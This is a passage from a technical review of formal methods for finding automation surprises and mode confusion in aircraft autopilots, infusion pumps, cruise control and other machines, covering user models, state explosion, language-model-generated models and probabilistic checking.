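Rushby accepted that nobody can know pilots' actual models, but replied that the check aims to refute designs. An analyst looking for possible surprises, rather than trying to prove there are none, needs only a plausible user model that leads to one. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) therefore treats a mismatch as a sign of a possible surprise and of a place where the design could be better.

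This reply is strongest when the fault is in the interface, because then no user model can be right, whatever the user has read or forgotten, and the analyst doesn't need to know what users believe. Rushby thought most automation surprises in the literature were of this kind, and Bredereke and Lankenau quote his view that the designs were so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". This was his reading of the published cases, not a count.

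If the fault is in the manual, a counterexample applies only to people who believe the manual. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that a model taken from training material is generic, and that one taken from an individual is partly random. They argue that a problem found in either still has "some chance" of recurring with other people, so its cause is worth looking for. Lankenau's mistaken belief that the wheelchair's wheels straighten whenever it stops seems easy for other drivers to share, but the analysis covered only him.

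Neither reply shows how many users hold the faulty model, which matters when a repair has drawbacks. Rushby's two models of altitude capture were wrong in opposite ways, so changing the autopilot to suit pilots who hold one model could surprise pilots who hold the other.

### Why a pass does not show understanding

Suppose the airline adopts one of Rushby's proposed changes, so that turning the altitude dial during Capture always sends the aircraft to the new altitude. The folk model, in which the aircraft goes to whatever altitude is shown in the window, now passes the check. But a pilot who still remembers the old manual will expect the aircraft to keep climbing without limit if she dials in an altitude it has already passed, and she will be surprised when it returns to that altitude.

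Checking one plausible user model can reveal a failure, but a conclusion about users in general would require checking every model that users hold. Checking more models helps, but there are too many to check them all. A user model with three states and four visible events has twelve pairs of state and event. Each pair can have an arrow to any of the three states or no arrow, so there are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible models. An analyst has to choose a few, and the choice depends on the same judgement about what users believe.

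Bredereke and Lankenau's argument does not work in reverse either. People who use the same machine and read the same manual may well share a mistake. But if one person's model is free of mistakes, that is little reason to think the next person's is too, because one different belief may be enough to cause a surprise.

Even a user who holds the right model can fail to apply it. Rushby notes that his approach does not cover difficulty in recalling the right model or excessive demands on attention. The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people, may have involved both. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the pilots confused two descent modes, probably because a late instruction from air traffic control had left them very busy. They intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have been about 1,000 feet per minute, but the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300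 feet per minute.

Hourizi and Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau summarise, argue that mode confusion involves more than a slip of perception. People tend to notice signs that confirm the mode they think they are in and overlook other signs. The check assumes that the user notices every sign the interface gives. An analyst could relax this assumption by treating some signs as unobserved, but would then have to decide which signs people overlook, and when.

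### Where user models come from

The manual is the easiest source of a user model because it is already written down. An analyst can also ask experts. Rushby believed that human factors specialists, working with the people who develop, document and use a system, should find it quite easy to suggest suitable models. The analyst can also interview or observe users, which Bredereke and Lankenau call notoriously difficult and expensive.

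Users' models change as they learn and forget. What a person knows about a machine also differs from what she has in mind while using it, since she concentrates on the part she thinks relevant to the task. Bredereke and Lankenau take this distinction from Cañas and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 115 participants and used different tasks to draw out their knowledge. Interviewing a pilot in an office may therefore produce a different model from the one she uses as her aircraft nears its target altitude.

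Testing users' knowledge is also difficult because people who control a system well can sometimes answer fewer questions about it than people who control it less well. Psychologists found this in experiments where people learned to control simulated systems, and some concluded that people have two opposed ways of learning, one conscious and one not. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered a simpler explanation by treating the systems as state machines. Good controllers see fewer different transitions, so they can answer questions about fewer of them. Two experiments found the negative relationship that this explanation predicts. If the same is true of pilots, a questionnaire will find that even very good ones have gaps in their knowledge, in situations they have seldom or never met.

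Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe an attempt to build a model from a questionnaire. Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, was studying for Airbus how little a pilot needs to know to fly the A340 safely and proficiently with its autopilot. He gave seven Airbus instructors and test pilots a questionnaire covering 268 possible mode transitions. They rated how important it was for a pilot to know each condition on a transition, from 1 ("not at all important") to 4 ("very important"). Conditions with an average rating above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, went into the model.

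One of these transitions engages both autopilots at once. The experts gave high ratings, between 3.0 and 4, to pushing both autopilot buttons, having an approach mode armed or engaged, and keeping the airspeed within its limits. The simplified model leaves out the conditions they rated 1.8 or less on average, which were the limits on pitch and bank angle and two other modes in which the transition is possible.

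This model is deliberately wrong about the machine. If the aircraft is banked at more than 40 degrees, a pilot who has learned the model will still expect both autopilots to engage, but they will not. An ordinary check would report an error state if the specification classes separated "both engaged" from "not both engaged". To call the model safe, the analyst has to decide that some wrong predictions are harmless, and here that decision came from the experts' ratings.

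The experts agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others. They had rated the conditions by recalling incidents and difficult cases, so the ratings could leave out a danger that none of them thought of. Crow and colleagues therefore proposed putting the ratings into Murφ, the program Rushby had used on the MD-88. An analyst could lower the threshold to add conditions to the pilot's model, or raise it to remove some, and rerun the search each time. The aim was to find the smallest model consistent with the autopilot, and so to test the experts' judgement against every sequence the machine model allows.

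This was a plan, and the paper reports no results for the A340. The questionnaire asked experts what pilots need to know, so the finished model would be a target for training. To answer the objection, somebody would have to test whether pilots meet that target.

### How rarely used rules drop out

Javaux also proposed an explanation of how a pilot's model comes to differ from the manual, and he developed it into a method in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002). As Bolton and colleagues describe it, he starts with a model containing everything the operator needs to know. He then estimates how often the operator has to use each part and lets the rarely used parts degrade, in line with the theory of implicit learning, which concerns what people learn through experience without deliberate study. For an autopilot, the degraded model led to mode confusion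 in rare operating conditions.

The A320's automatic speed protection is an example of a rule that pilots may lose in this way. Crow and colleagues describe how it could surprise a crew during an approach:

1. Air traffic control has delayed the descent, so the aircraft is too high and has to descend steeply. The pilot selects a mode that holds a chosen vertical speed.
2. Following Airbus's advice, she sets the altitude window to the height the aircraft should climb to if it has to abandon the landing. That height is above the aircraft.
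3. She extends the flaps too early. The maximum permitted speed falls at once, and the aircraft is now above it.
4. To reduce speed, the autopilot switches to a mode that flies towards the altitude in the window. The aircraft starts to climb, although the pilots expect it to descend.

This happened several times in airline service. The protection activates rarely, if ever, in a pilot's career, and the altitude window is also rarely set above a descending aircraft. To foresee the climb, the pilot would have to recall both rules and connect them with the routine action of extending the flaps.

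Crow and colleagues modelled this part of the autopilot with six variables and about ten rules. They then left the rare transition out of the user model, and Murφ found the sequence that had surprised the crews. Like Rushby's analysis of the MD-88, this reconstructed a known event. The analysts had removed the transition that caused the trouble, so the search was bound to find a mismatch. A harder test of Javaux's account would be to remove every rule below a certain frequency, without knowing which ones had caused incidents, and see whether the resulting counterexamples match the events that pilots report.

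The account improves on guessing because it gives a reason for choosing one simplified model over another. An analyst who knew how often pilots meet each situation could derive something like Rushby's folk model by a rule that others can repeat and criticise. But frequency is unlikely to be the only influence on what pilots remember. A pilot may remember a rare rule because it once frightened her, or forget a common one because the autopilot handles it for her.

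### Models learned from a simulated driver

Another source is a program that simulates human thinking. Psychologists build general assumptions about perception, memory and decision-making into software called a cognitive architecture, and a researcher adds the knowledge needed for a particular task. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used an architecture called ACT-R, in which a rule selects the next mental step or movement about every 50 milliseconds.

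Their simulated driver follows another car along a single lane. It compares the time gap between the cars with a desired gap and chooses an acceleration. The researchers ran L*, the algorithm Combéfis had used to learn user models, on this simulation. L* submitted sequences of time gaps, sorted into four levels, and recorded the driver's accelerations and the mental rules it used. The result was a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each level in every state.

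They then combined the learned model with models of the cars and computed a controller for a driver-assistance system. The controller does nothing when there is no hazard, warns the driver when the risk is low, and overrides her acceleration when it is high. In the combined model, this strategy keeps the following car from overtaking the leading one before it reaches its destination.

The learned model describes what a driver does, so that the car can predict her actions. The user models in the check describe what a user expects the machine to do, so the 13 states cannot replace the manual in a search for error states. To get a user model from ACT-R, an analyst would have to simulate a driver learning about the car and then record the simulated driver's predictions of what the car will do.

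The learned model is also several steps removed from a real driver. ACT-R can include random variation between people and between occasions, but the learned model always gives the same response to the same sequence. It also only approximates the simulated driver, because ACT-R models can behave in ways that no finite state machine reproduces exactly. The researchers planned to run the finished controller with the full simulation and correct the learned model where it failed, but had not yet done this for the driving example. Hajnorouzi and colleagues write that tests with people are still needed to show how well the learned models generalise to real behaviour.

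Researchers have also put simpler cognitive models directly into formal analyses. Bolton and colleagues describe one by Curzon and colleagues, in which a cash machine customer wants money and also wants her card back. Using a theorem prover, a program for constructing mathematical proofs, Curzon and colleagues found that she could take the cash, regard her main goal as achieved, and leave the card behind. They then proved that returning the card before the cash avoids this problem. The customer's beliefs about either machine could be entirely correct, so checking the manual against the machine would not have found the fault.

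### Testing the predictions on people

An experiment would answer the objection most directly. Researchers would run the check, put people in situations where it predicts a mistake and in similar ones where it does not, and ask them what the machine will do next. If the method describes real users well, wrong answers should cluster where the check predicted mistakes.

Bolton and colleagues proposed a similar combination of formal search and experiments. Experiments with people are expensive and rarely reach the unusual conditions in which systems fail, so a formal search could find suspicious situations and tests with participants could then show whether the problems occur. Their review cites no study that had done this. The analyses of the two altitude captures, the A320 and the wheelchair did not include such an experiment either, so they do not measure how often a formally predicted fault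 matches a participant's error.

The MD-88 simulator study comes closest among them to a test with pilots, but Palmer reported it before Rushby built his model. The sequence Rushby analysed comes from a single crew, so a formal search would help in planning an experiment. An instructor who already knows the sequence can bring every crew close to the target altitude with the capture setting armed and ask what will happen if they select Vertical Speed.

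Some experiments validate other kinds of model. According to Bolton and colleagues, researchers have turned formal models of interfaces into working programs, let participants use them, and compared the participants' actions with those predicted by a formal description of their task. Others have shown that formal cognitive models can be tested experimentally. These studies concern people's actions, which an observer can record. A user with a false belief can act correctly for a long time, until she reaches a situation where the belief matters.

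Psychologists have tools for studying what users believe about a machine. In *Finite-state Automata*, Buchner and Funke proposed using state machines to design learning tasks, partly because the formal description suggests systematic ways to diagnose what somebody has learned. An experimenter using such a task would know every transition in the machine and could ask about each one.

An experiment on surprise would also have to allow for what participants learn from being surprised. *Learning about hidden events in system interactions* (1987) presents experimental evidence that when a computer does something users don't expect, they suppose that something hidden has happened and try to connect it with their own actions. The owner of the reading lamp might work out in this way that the switch contains a latch. A participant who has met one counterexample may therefore have a different mental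 model when she meets the next, so researchers could not just repeat the trial with her and count her errors.

### Methods that need no user model

Analysts can avoid the objection by leaving the user's beliefs out of the analysis. For example, they can search for design features that often cause trouble. Leveson and her colleagues grouped such features into six categories, which Bredereke and Lankenau list as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode transitions, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. An indirect mode transition happens without an explicit command from the operator. One example is the MD-88's change to Altitude Capture, which led Leveson and Palmer to the autopilot's fault.

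An analyst can use the list without a manual or a guess about pilots, and model checkers can do much of the search. But a feature on the list may not surprise anyone. In Rushby's repaired version of the MD-88 autopilot, the aircraft still enters Altitude Capture by itself, so an analyst using the list would flag that transition both before and after the repair, even though the check finds no error in the repaired version. The list can also miss a fault that lies only in the manual, as in the car transmission with the two-part LOW display.

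Another approach is to test properties that any good interface should have. Bolton and colleagues report four groups of these from Campos and Harrison:

- **Reachability:** the user can get from one state of the interface to another.
- **Visibility:** an action eventually produces feedback.
- **Task-related properties:** the interface lets the user achieve a particular goal.
- **Reliability:** the interface behaves in ways that support safe use.

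Campos and Harrison applied such properties to an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. They tested whether the top line of its screen showed one of three particular messages exactly when the pump was delivering medicine. The search found a counterexample in which pressing a function key during an infusion replaced the message on the top line with a different one. A nurse looking at the screen then could not tell from that line that the pump was running.

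This finding about the pump is precise and holds whatever the nurse has learned, but it does not establish that she would be confused. She may remember that the infusion is running because she pressed the key herself a second earlier, or she may hear the pump. Bolton and colleagues recommend that a usability expert examine each violation, or that researchers test it with users. Even if the property held, a nurse could still misunderstand the three messages.

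A third method starts from what people do. Human factors engineers often describe a job as a hierarchy of activities, with conditions for starting and finishing each one, and this description can become part of a formal model. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, used separate models of the operator's mission, the operator's task, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. The aim is to find dangerous outcomes in the whole system, rather than false predictions in a user model.

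In an example from the review by Bolton and colleagues, a driver is approaching a traffic light. She reaches the speed she wants and switches on cruise control. When another car merges, she accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed. The light turns red and she takes her foot off the accelerator. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it, and enters the intersection without stopping. She may know that cruise control holds the set speed after she releases the accelerator, in which case a check of her user model would find nothing wrong. The search cannot show whether a real driver would notice and brake in time.

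Bolton, Bass and colleagues extended this method to include users' mistakes. One version adds basic errors to every action in the task model, such as omitting or repeating it. Another lets the modelled operator misapply the conditions for starting or finishing an activity, to represent lapses of attention. The analyst limits the number of errors, partly because each additional one makes the search larger. The researchers found problems this way in models of a radiation therapy machine and a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief.

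With generated errors, the analyst does not have to foresee which mistakes will be dangerous. But the method does not explain why anyone would make a particular mistake, so it cannot distinguish likely mistakes from very unlikely ones. It can also miss what people do when they are surprised. A pilot whose aircraft climbs when she expected it to descend may start pressing buttons to regain control, and the search will not try those actions unless the task model or its permitted errors include them.

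## How large and realistic a system can be checked?

Most of the models described so far are small. The car transmission has eight states, Rushby's repaired MD-88 autopilot has seven, and the search of the wheelchair covered about 100,000. Hospital and cockpit equipment often has many more states, partly because people enter numbers into it.

The Baxter Ipump lets a patient give herself painkillers by pressing a button, within limits that a nurse has programmed. The settings include seven numbers, such as the size of a dose, the delay between doses and the hourly maximum. If each could be anything from 0 to 99,999, there would be 100,000⁷ = 10³⁵ combinations. A computer that examined a billion per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years. Every added part multiplies the number of states, a problem computer scientists call state explosion.

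Many model checkers reduce the work by handling large sets of states together. They store each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions. A set such as "all states where the dose is below the limit" can then take up little memory even if it contains billions of states. But some diagrams become too large to store as the program builds them.

### What it took to check an infusion pump

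In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass describe trying to check a model of the Ipump on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The program took more than 24 hours to turn their first model into a diagram, then ran out of memory during the search.

They began by rewriting the model without removing any of the pump's functions. It had stored numbers twice, once as separate digits for the display and once as a single value for the pump's calculations, so they kept only the value. They replaced decimals with whole numbers ten times as large, and gave each setting its own maximum. They then made cuts:

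- The model tried only a few prescriptions instead of every valid one.
- The nurse could no longer choose the units.
- She could no longer repeatedly run the pump to clear air from the tube, or stop the initial dose partway through.
- The lock and the security code disappeared.
- The screen no longer went blank after three seconds without a button press, and the alert that could follow disappeared too.

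The whole procedure then took about 5.9 hours, of which 5.4 went on building the diagram.

Each cut removed something that could confuse a nurse. Leaving out the blank screen especially limits the search for automation surprises, because the pump blanks its screen by itself. The MD-88's pilots lost track of their autopilot after a similar automatic change. A search of the reduced model cannot show whether a nurse might mistake a blank screen for a pump that is switched off.

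The completed search also showed only that it was possible to enter a prescription correctly. Bolton and Bass asked the program to prove that this was impossible, intending it to find a counterexample, and it did. The modelled nurse could press any button at any time and had no beliefs about the pump. In later work they replaced her with one who followed the programming procedure, and verification took longer.

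### False alarms and missed faults

Computer scientists call this kind of simplification abstraction, and one of the two ways it can mislead is by producing false alarms. Suppose an analyst replaces the pump's running total of medicine with two values, "below the hourly limit" and "at the limit". The model can no longer count doses, so it has to allow any dose to reach the limit, even the first. The search may then return a counterexample in which the pump refuses a second dose that the real pump would deliver. Somebody who knows the pump can dismiss this counterexample.

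By contrast, a model that leaves out functions or values can do less than the machine, so the search may miss a real fault and produce no counterexample to investigate.

Campos, Sousa and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, describe a successful check that depended on a small model. They studied the ground equipment that the Brazilian Space Launcher Program uses to test and prepare a satellite launcher. Their tool, IVY, translates a description of an interface into input for a model checker and suggests properties to test. One of the equipment's six subsystems has 23 screen panels, each with an access button that turns yellow when a measurement on the panel needs attention and red for a more serious alarm.

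The researchers tested whether the button always changes colour when a new problem arises with one particular measurement. The property failed for yellow, because another measurement might already have turned the button yellow. It held for red only because this version of the model had just two measurements, and the other one could not turn the button red. With more measurements in the model, the property failed for red too.

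The operators explained that the button was meant only as a general call for attention, so they did not consider this a fault. Another search showed that the operations manual did not properly explain what happens when a non-critical measurement goes into alert. In the model, a measurement could appear in red after the operator had acknowledged the alert, and Campos and colleagues note that this could surprise her. They also found five panels with no access to help, including the login and logout panels. Experts thought this was sensible for the logout panel.

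The larger version of the model covered navigation among all 23 panels but only four of them in detail, with four measurements. It had about 8 million reachable states. Testing each property described here took less than five minutes, but adding measurements increased the time considerably.

Campos and colleagues built their model entirely from the operations manual, so it corresponds to the user model in the check, although it is much more detailed than anything an operator would memorise. They tested whether the manual's description was complete and consistent, not whether the software matched it. Testing the match would require a machine model built from the software.

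### A prototype of the Boeing 777 autopilot

Combéfis and colleagues started from an existing model of part of the Boeing 777's autopilot. NASA researchers had built it in ADEPT, a tool that designers use to try out an interface together with the logic behind it. The model's 38 logic tables cover the aircraft's lateral movement, vertical movement and airspeed. Each column gives a set of conditions and the changes that follow when they hold.

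The definition of full control did not fit this prototype well, because it describes what users learn from events, while a cockpit display also shows values that stay visible. Combéfis and colleagues therefore labelled each machine state with what the pilot can read in it. In the user model, they attached a condition to each action, such as "if the display shows this value, this command is available". The pilot may ignore the display until she needs it. For a mode label that stays lit, this works better than modelling the label as an event she has to notice.

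They proved that a program can convert these extended models into ordinary ones without changing the outcome of the check. The conversion treats reading the display as a separate event just before each action. This at most doubles the number of states in the machine model, and the existing programs for full control can then run on the converted models.

The full autopilot was still too large to check because it has many variables, some with very large ranges, so the researchers analysed subsets of the tables and simplified the numbers. One of the resulting models had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, and the smallest full-control user model for it had 25 states and 180 transitions. A pilot would have about 300 times fewer states to keep track of, but would still need to know about seven transitions in each state, close to the machine's average of 7.5 commands per state. The number stays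 high because a full-control user model has to include every available command.

The program found a potential mode confusion in the table that governs airspeed. It could not produce an adequate user model and returned a sequence of events showing why. The researchers traced that sequence by hand to the tables responsible. The result concerns a partial prototype, so it is not evidence of a fault in the 777.

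Checking an autopilot in parts can also miss surprises that involve more than one part. On the A320, for example, excess speed triggered a speed protection that changed the vertical mode and made the aircraft climb. An analysis of the airspeed tables alone would not include that mode change.

### Flight guidance and cruise control

Theorem proving avoids the search, because a proof can cover every value of a variable at once. But a person usually has to guide the program, which shifts work from the computer to the analyst. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, compare two earlier analyses of flight guidance systems, which calculate how an aircraft should steer. Butler and colleagues listed the conditions for each mode change by hand and verified that the change followed, but their method did not guarantee that the list was complete. Joshi,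 Miller and Heimdahl found every instance of the design flaws they were looking for, but the proof program they used was not fully automatic.

Byrnes and Sturton wanted a complete list from an automatic search. They studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or at a set distance from the car in front, as defined in a 2018 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Their model has seven modes: Off, Standby, Following, Speed Control, Hold, Override and Error. They tested four properties, based on Leveson and her colleagues' list of features that tend to confuse operators:

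| Property | What it requires | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same mode, driver input, surroundings and internal values always lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The next mode does not depend on internal values that the driver cannot see | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | When the driver acts, her action and the current mode alone determine the next mode | 8 | 8 |
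| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without an action by the driver | 24 | 18 |

To test the first three, the program runs two copies of the cruise control and looks for a case where they receive the same inputs but enter different modes. After each violation, it excludes that case and searches again, until none remain. This produced 116 violations, which Byrnes and Sturton traced to seven ambiguities. Their earlier poster, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (2019), reported 23 violations of determinism, caused by three ambiguities, and 52 violations of the interface properties.

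The standard does not specify, for example, what should happen if the driver presses the cancel button just as the car in front slows down. The cruise control could enter Standby because she cancelled or Following because of the slower car. Byrnes and Sturton included both outcomes in the model wherever the standard was unclear.

A particular car may still behave consistently despite violations of determinism in the standard, because its manufacturer has to choose one outcome when it writes the software. But a driver who changes to another make could be surprised, even if both cars follow the standard. Byrnes and Sturton propose resolving four of the ambiguities, for instance by giving the driver's input priority over changes in traffic. They leave the other three, such as unannounced switches between Following and Speed Control, to the design of the display.

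### When motion and time matter

A search of modes cannot show whether a confused driver would crash, so Byrnes and Sturton also modelled each violation with equations for the movement of three cars. The driver acted on the mode she believed she was in. In eight traffic situations, she wanted to stay in her lane or change lanes while the cars ahead and behind sped up or slowed down. They assumed that she always noticed her mistake after 1.5 seconds and corrected it. They called a violation dangerous if she could avoid a crash from fewer starting conditions than a driver who knew the mode.

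Suppose she believes the car is in Following, so she does nothing when the car in front brakes. In fact it is in Speed Control and keeps its speed. The model starts the cars 4.5 metres apart, and the hardest braking it allows is 4.33 metres per second squared. If both cars start at the same speed, the gap shrinks in 1.5 seconds by

½ × 4.33 × 1.5² ≈ 4.9 metres,

so they collide before she reacts. But 4.5 metres is a very short gap. At 30 metres per second, a car covers it in 0.15 seconds. The total of 62 dangerous violations might be different with a more usual distance.

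In 2002, Oishi, Tomlin and colleagues followed Degani's approach to check an interface for automatic landing, combining modes with continuous motion. Byrnes and Sturton describe the group's aim as finding the boundaries in the aircraft's motion at which the automation changes mode by itself.

The altitude captures show why such boundaries are useful. In Rushby's model of the MD-88, the aircraft can come near the target altitude at any moment. On the airliner that Degani and colleagues studied, the climb rate determines how far below the target the autopilot starts the capture. A model that includes this rule would exclude sequences that no flight could produce and show how long the pilot has to act. For example, an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute reaches a boundary 1,000 feet above it in 15 seconds.

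Solvers for such equations give less exact answers than a search of a finite model. The solver that Byrnes and Sturton used can prove that a set of equations has no solution, but when it reports that one exists, this is certain only within a chosen margin of error.

An analyst can also add a clock to an ordinary state machine to represent time, but clocks add to state explosion. A timer that counts to three seconds in tenths of a second has 31 values, so it can multiply the number of states by 31. Four such timers running independently could multiply it by 923,521.

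### Who builds the models

The launcher work gives an idea of the effort involved. A master's student, Manuel Sousa, modelled two subsystems and several variants in six months. He had studied formal methods but not human-computer interaction, and he spent much of the time reading the manual and comparing ways to model the launcher. A more experienced colleague then validated the model within a week.

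Part of this work was checking that the model matched its builders' intentions. Two contradictory rules can leave a model with no possible behaviour, and then every property of the form "X always holds" is true of it. The team therefore tested the opposite of some properties they had already proved, because both could hold only if the model had no possible behaviour.

Modelling takes less work when a designer has already written down the machine's logic precisely. Combéfis and colleagues could translate the 777 tables automatically, and they thought it would have been very hard to do this reliably by hand.

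Outsiders often lack information about a machine's internal workings. Bolton and Bass had little documentation of the Ipump's, so they relied on the operator's manual, hospital staff and the pump itself. This is a particular problem when checking user models, because if an analyst takes both the machine model and the user model from the manual, the two models will agree even where the manual is wrong. Degani and colleagues found the capture-start rule because they had flown the simulator.

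### Models written by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, could take over some of the writing. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PAT-Agent*, describe a system that turns a description in ordinary English into a formal model:

1. One language model lists the system's variables and actions, with the conditions for each action, and writes a plan.
2. Another turns the plan into code for a model checker called PAT.
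3. The user supplies the properties to test and states, for each one, whether she expects it to hold.
4. If PAT's verdict differs from her expectation, the system uses the counterexample to revise the model. It tries this up to five times.

This produced better results on 40 modelling tasks than asking language models to write the formal model directly. A user study also found the system accessible to people with little experience of formal methods.

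Success in these tests means that the verdicts match what the user expected. This makes sense when designing a new system, because a failed property is a reason to change the design, but it could defeat the purpose of checking an existing machine. Suppose an analyst enters the property "the pilot's prediction is always right" for the MD-88 autopilot and says she expects it to hold. PAT finds the altitude bust, and the system treats this as a mistake in the model. It can repair a model by tightening the condition under which an action is possible, so it might make Vertical Speed unavailable near the target altitude. The property would then pass, but the model would describe a safer autopilot than the one in the aircraft.

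Better language models would not remove this problem, because the procedure revises the machine model whenever the result is unexpected. An analyst could avoid it by letting the system correct only errors that she has confirmed against the machine, and by asking about the pilot's predictions only after the machine model is finished.

Errors in a generated model can also go unnoticed. In the car transmission, a push up from the third torque mode of low speed leads to high instead of medium. If a language model omitted this exception, the simplest display would pass the check, and there would be no counterexample to investigate. If it added an exception that does not exist, the search might return a false counterexample, but an engineer could find the mistake by trying the sequence in the vehicle. Passes therefore need more scrutiny than failures when a language model has written the machine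 model. Engineers could run many sequences of events on both the model and the real machine and compare the results.

Using the same language model to build formal models of both the machine and the manual adds another risk. If it misreads a term the same way both times, the two formal models will match on that term, and the check will not find the error.

### Use by manufacturers and regulators

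None of these studies reports that a regulator requires the check or that a manufacturer uses it routinely. One manufacturer did provide simulator time for the study of altitude capture, and Airbus was the client for Javaux's work on the A340. Byrnes and Sturton analysed the cruise control standard as university researchers.

The Brazilian work comes closest to regular use. The launcher's ground system was due for replacement, and the Space Institute responsible for it, where one of the authors worked, wanted a set of verified requirements against which to accept new versions. Campos and colleagues say that the properties they tested express requirements that regulators recognise as reducing risk, but this recognition does not extend to the method. They also describe formal methods as "still not widespread" and say that people usually verify such interfaces by inspecting documents and analysing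 test results.

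## Can the check work on a machine that behaves randomly?

Heymann and Degani's method assumes a deterministic machine, but some machines behave randomly. Suppose the car transmission is simplified to three states, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, and has a fault. When the driver pushes the lever up from LOW, the transmission goes to MEDIUM with probability 0.98 and to HIGH with probability 0.02. Every other push works as before. These probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that the engineer knows them exactly, because unknown probabilities are a separate problem.

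The reading lamp also seemed unpredictable to its owner, but whether its latch would catch was already determined, so an engineer could in principle have connected the latch to an indicator. In this transmission, nothing determines the outcome before the driver pushes, so no sensor could warn her.

### What determinism does in the proof

If a machine is deterministic, a full display and a complete manual always pass the check. The faulty transmission is not deterministic, so they may fail. A complete manual has two arrows for a push up from LOW, and the driver cannot know which will apply. If the manual has only the arrow to MEDIUM, the search reaches the error state (HIGH, MEDIUM). If it has only the arrow to HIGH, the search reaches the error state (MEDIUM, HIGH). A driver who sees only her own pushes therefore has no adequate user model.

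The method for computing the smallest user model fails at the same point. Heymann and Degani build the model's states from compatible sets, relying on a single state being "trivially" compatible with itself. In a deterministic machine, their test for pairs never rejects a state paired with itself. Here it rejects LOW paired with itself, because a push up can lead from LOW to either MEDIUM or HIGH. LOW then belongs to no compatible set, so the method cannot assign it to any state of the user model.

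The check needs to change only if a random event can lead to incompatible states, meaning states that the user has to tell apart, now or later.

### Treating chance as possibility

The easiest fix is to delete the probabilities and record only which outcomes are possible. The search then follows every branch, and the interface passes only if no branch leads to an error state. A pass would hold whatever the probabilities were.

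Very few real machines would pass the check. The faulty transmission fails it, and would still fail if the wrong gear engaged only once in a billion pushes. Bulbs burn out and relays stick, so almost any command can have an outcome that the manual does not predict.

The published checks avoided this by leaving such failures out. Rushby's model of the MD-88 has no rule in which the pilot presses the capture button and a broken circuit keeps the press from registering. That was reasonable, since he was looking for design faults, but an analyst who uses a deterministic model has in effect decided that events below some unstated probability are too unlikely to count.

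An analyst could instead let the manual list both outcomes and apply Bredereke and Lankenau's refinement test. Under that test, a driver who expects either MEDIUM or HIGH cannot be surprised by either gear. The faulty transmission would then pass, but so would one that shifted into either gear with equal probability.

### Displaying each outcome

Another repair is to add a label that shows the user the new gear after every shift. In the machine model, the engineer then replaces the single event "push up" with two events, "up into MEDIUM" and "up into HIGH". Each event always has the same result, so the model is deterministic again. The user model has an arrow for each event, and the search finds no error states.

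The same trick works for any machine whose random outcomes are all visible. It makes the events deterministic, but the machine remains unpredictable. The driver still has one lever and cannot choose which of the two events her push will produce. Her task also requires her to know which speed comes next, and she cannot learn that from the label. The design nevertheless satisfies full control, because she always knows her commands.

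Whether following the machine is enough depends on what the user can do after an unwelcome outcome. A driver who finds herself in HIGH can usually push the lever down again. A radiation therapy machine that chose its beam at random and displayed the choice only after treating the patient would pass the same check, even though its operator could not undo the treatment.

### Limiting the probability of an error

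An analyst who wants to count wrong predictions against a machine, without rejecting every machine that allows them, has to calculate how likely they are. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can already do this. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove the correctness of algorithms that make random choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) explains that such a program takes a model with probabilities and checks whether the probability of satisfying a requirement is above or below a threshold.

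The usual model is a Markov decision process. As *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines it, this consists of a finite set of states S, a starting state, a finite set of actions Act, labels that mark some states as having a property, and a function

δ: S × Act → Dist(S),

which gives, for each action possible in a state, a probability distribution over the next states. The model has no probabilities for the actions themselves. This suits the transmission, where the driver chooses her pushes and chance chooses the gear. If there are no choices at all, only chance, the model is a Markov chain.

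The composite model fits this form with a small change, although Heymann and Degani did not propose it. Each state is still a pair (q, p). When event σ occurs, the probability of moving from (q, p) to (q′, p′) is the probability that the machine moves from q to q′, provided that what the display then shows takes the user model from p to p′. Otherwise it is zero. The analyst labels the pairs that count as errors and replaces the question "can the search reach an error?" with a limit such as

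P≤0.05 [F "error"],

which means that the probability of ever reaching an error is at most 5 per cent.

In this form the limit is useless for the faulty transmission. A driver who keeps shifting up from LOW will eventually get the wrong gear, so the probability of ever getting it is 1, even if the fault occurs only once in a billion pushes. The limit has to cover a set period or be stated as a rate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give examples from computer networks, such as a mean time to failure of at least 200 hours, or long-run availability of at least 98 per cent.

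Suppose that the analyst chooses 100 lever pushes, starting in LOW. Because the driver's choices have no probabilities, the program computes the highest and lowest values that any choices could produce. The lowest is 2 per cent. She has to push up once to leave LOW, but can then move between MEDIUM and HIGH without risk. The highest comes from alternating up and down, which gives 50 risky shifts:

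1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A fault that occurs in one shift out of fifty therefore gives this driver a 64 per cent chance of at least one surprise. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the engineer would have to cut the probability of the wrong gear to about 0.1 per cent per shift, roughly a twentieth of its present value.

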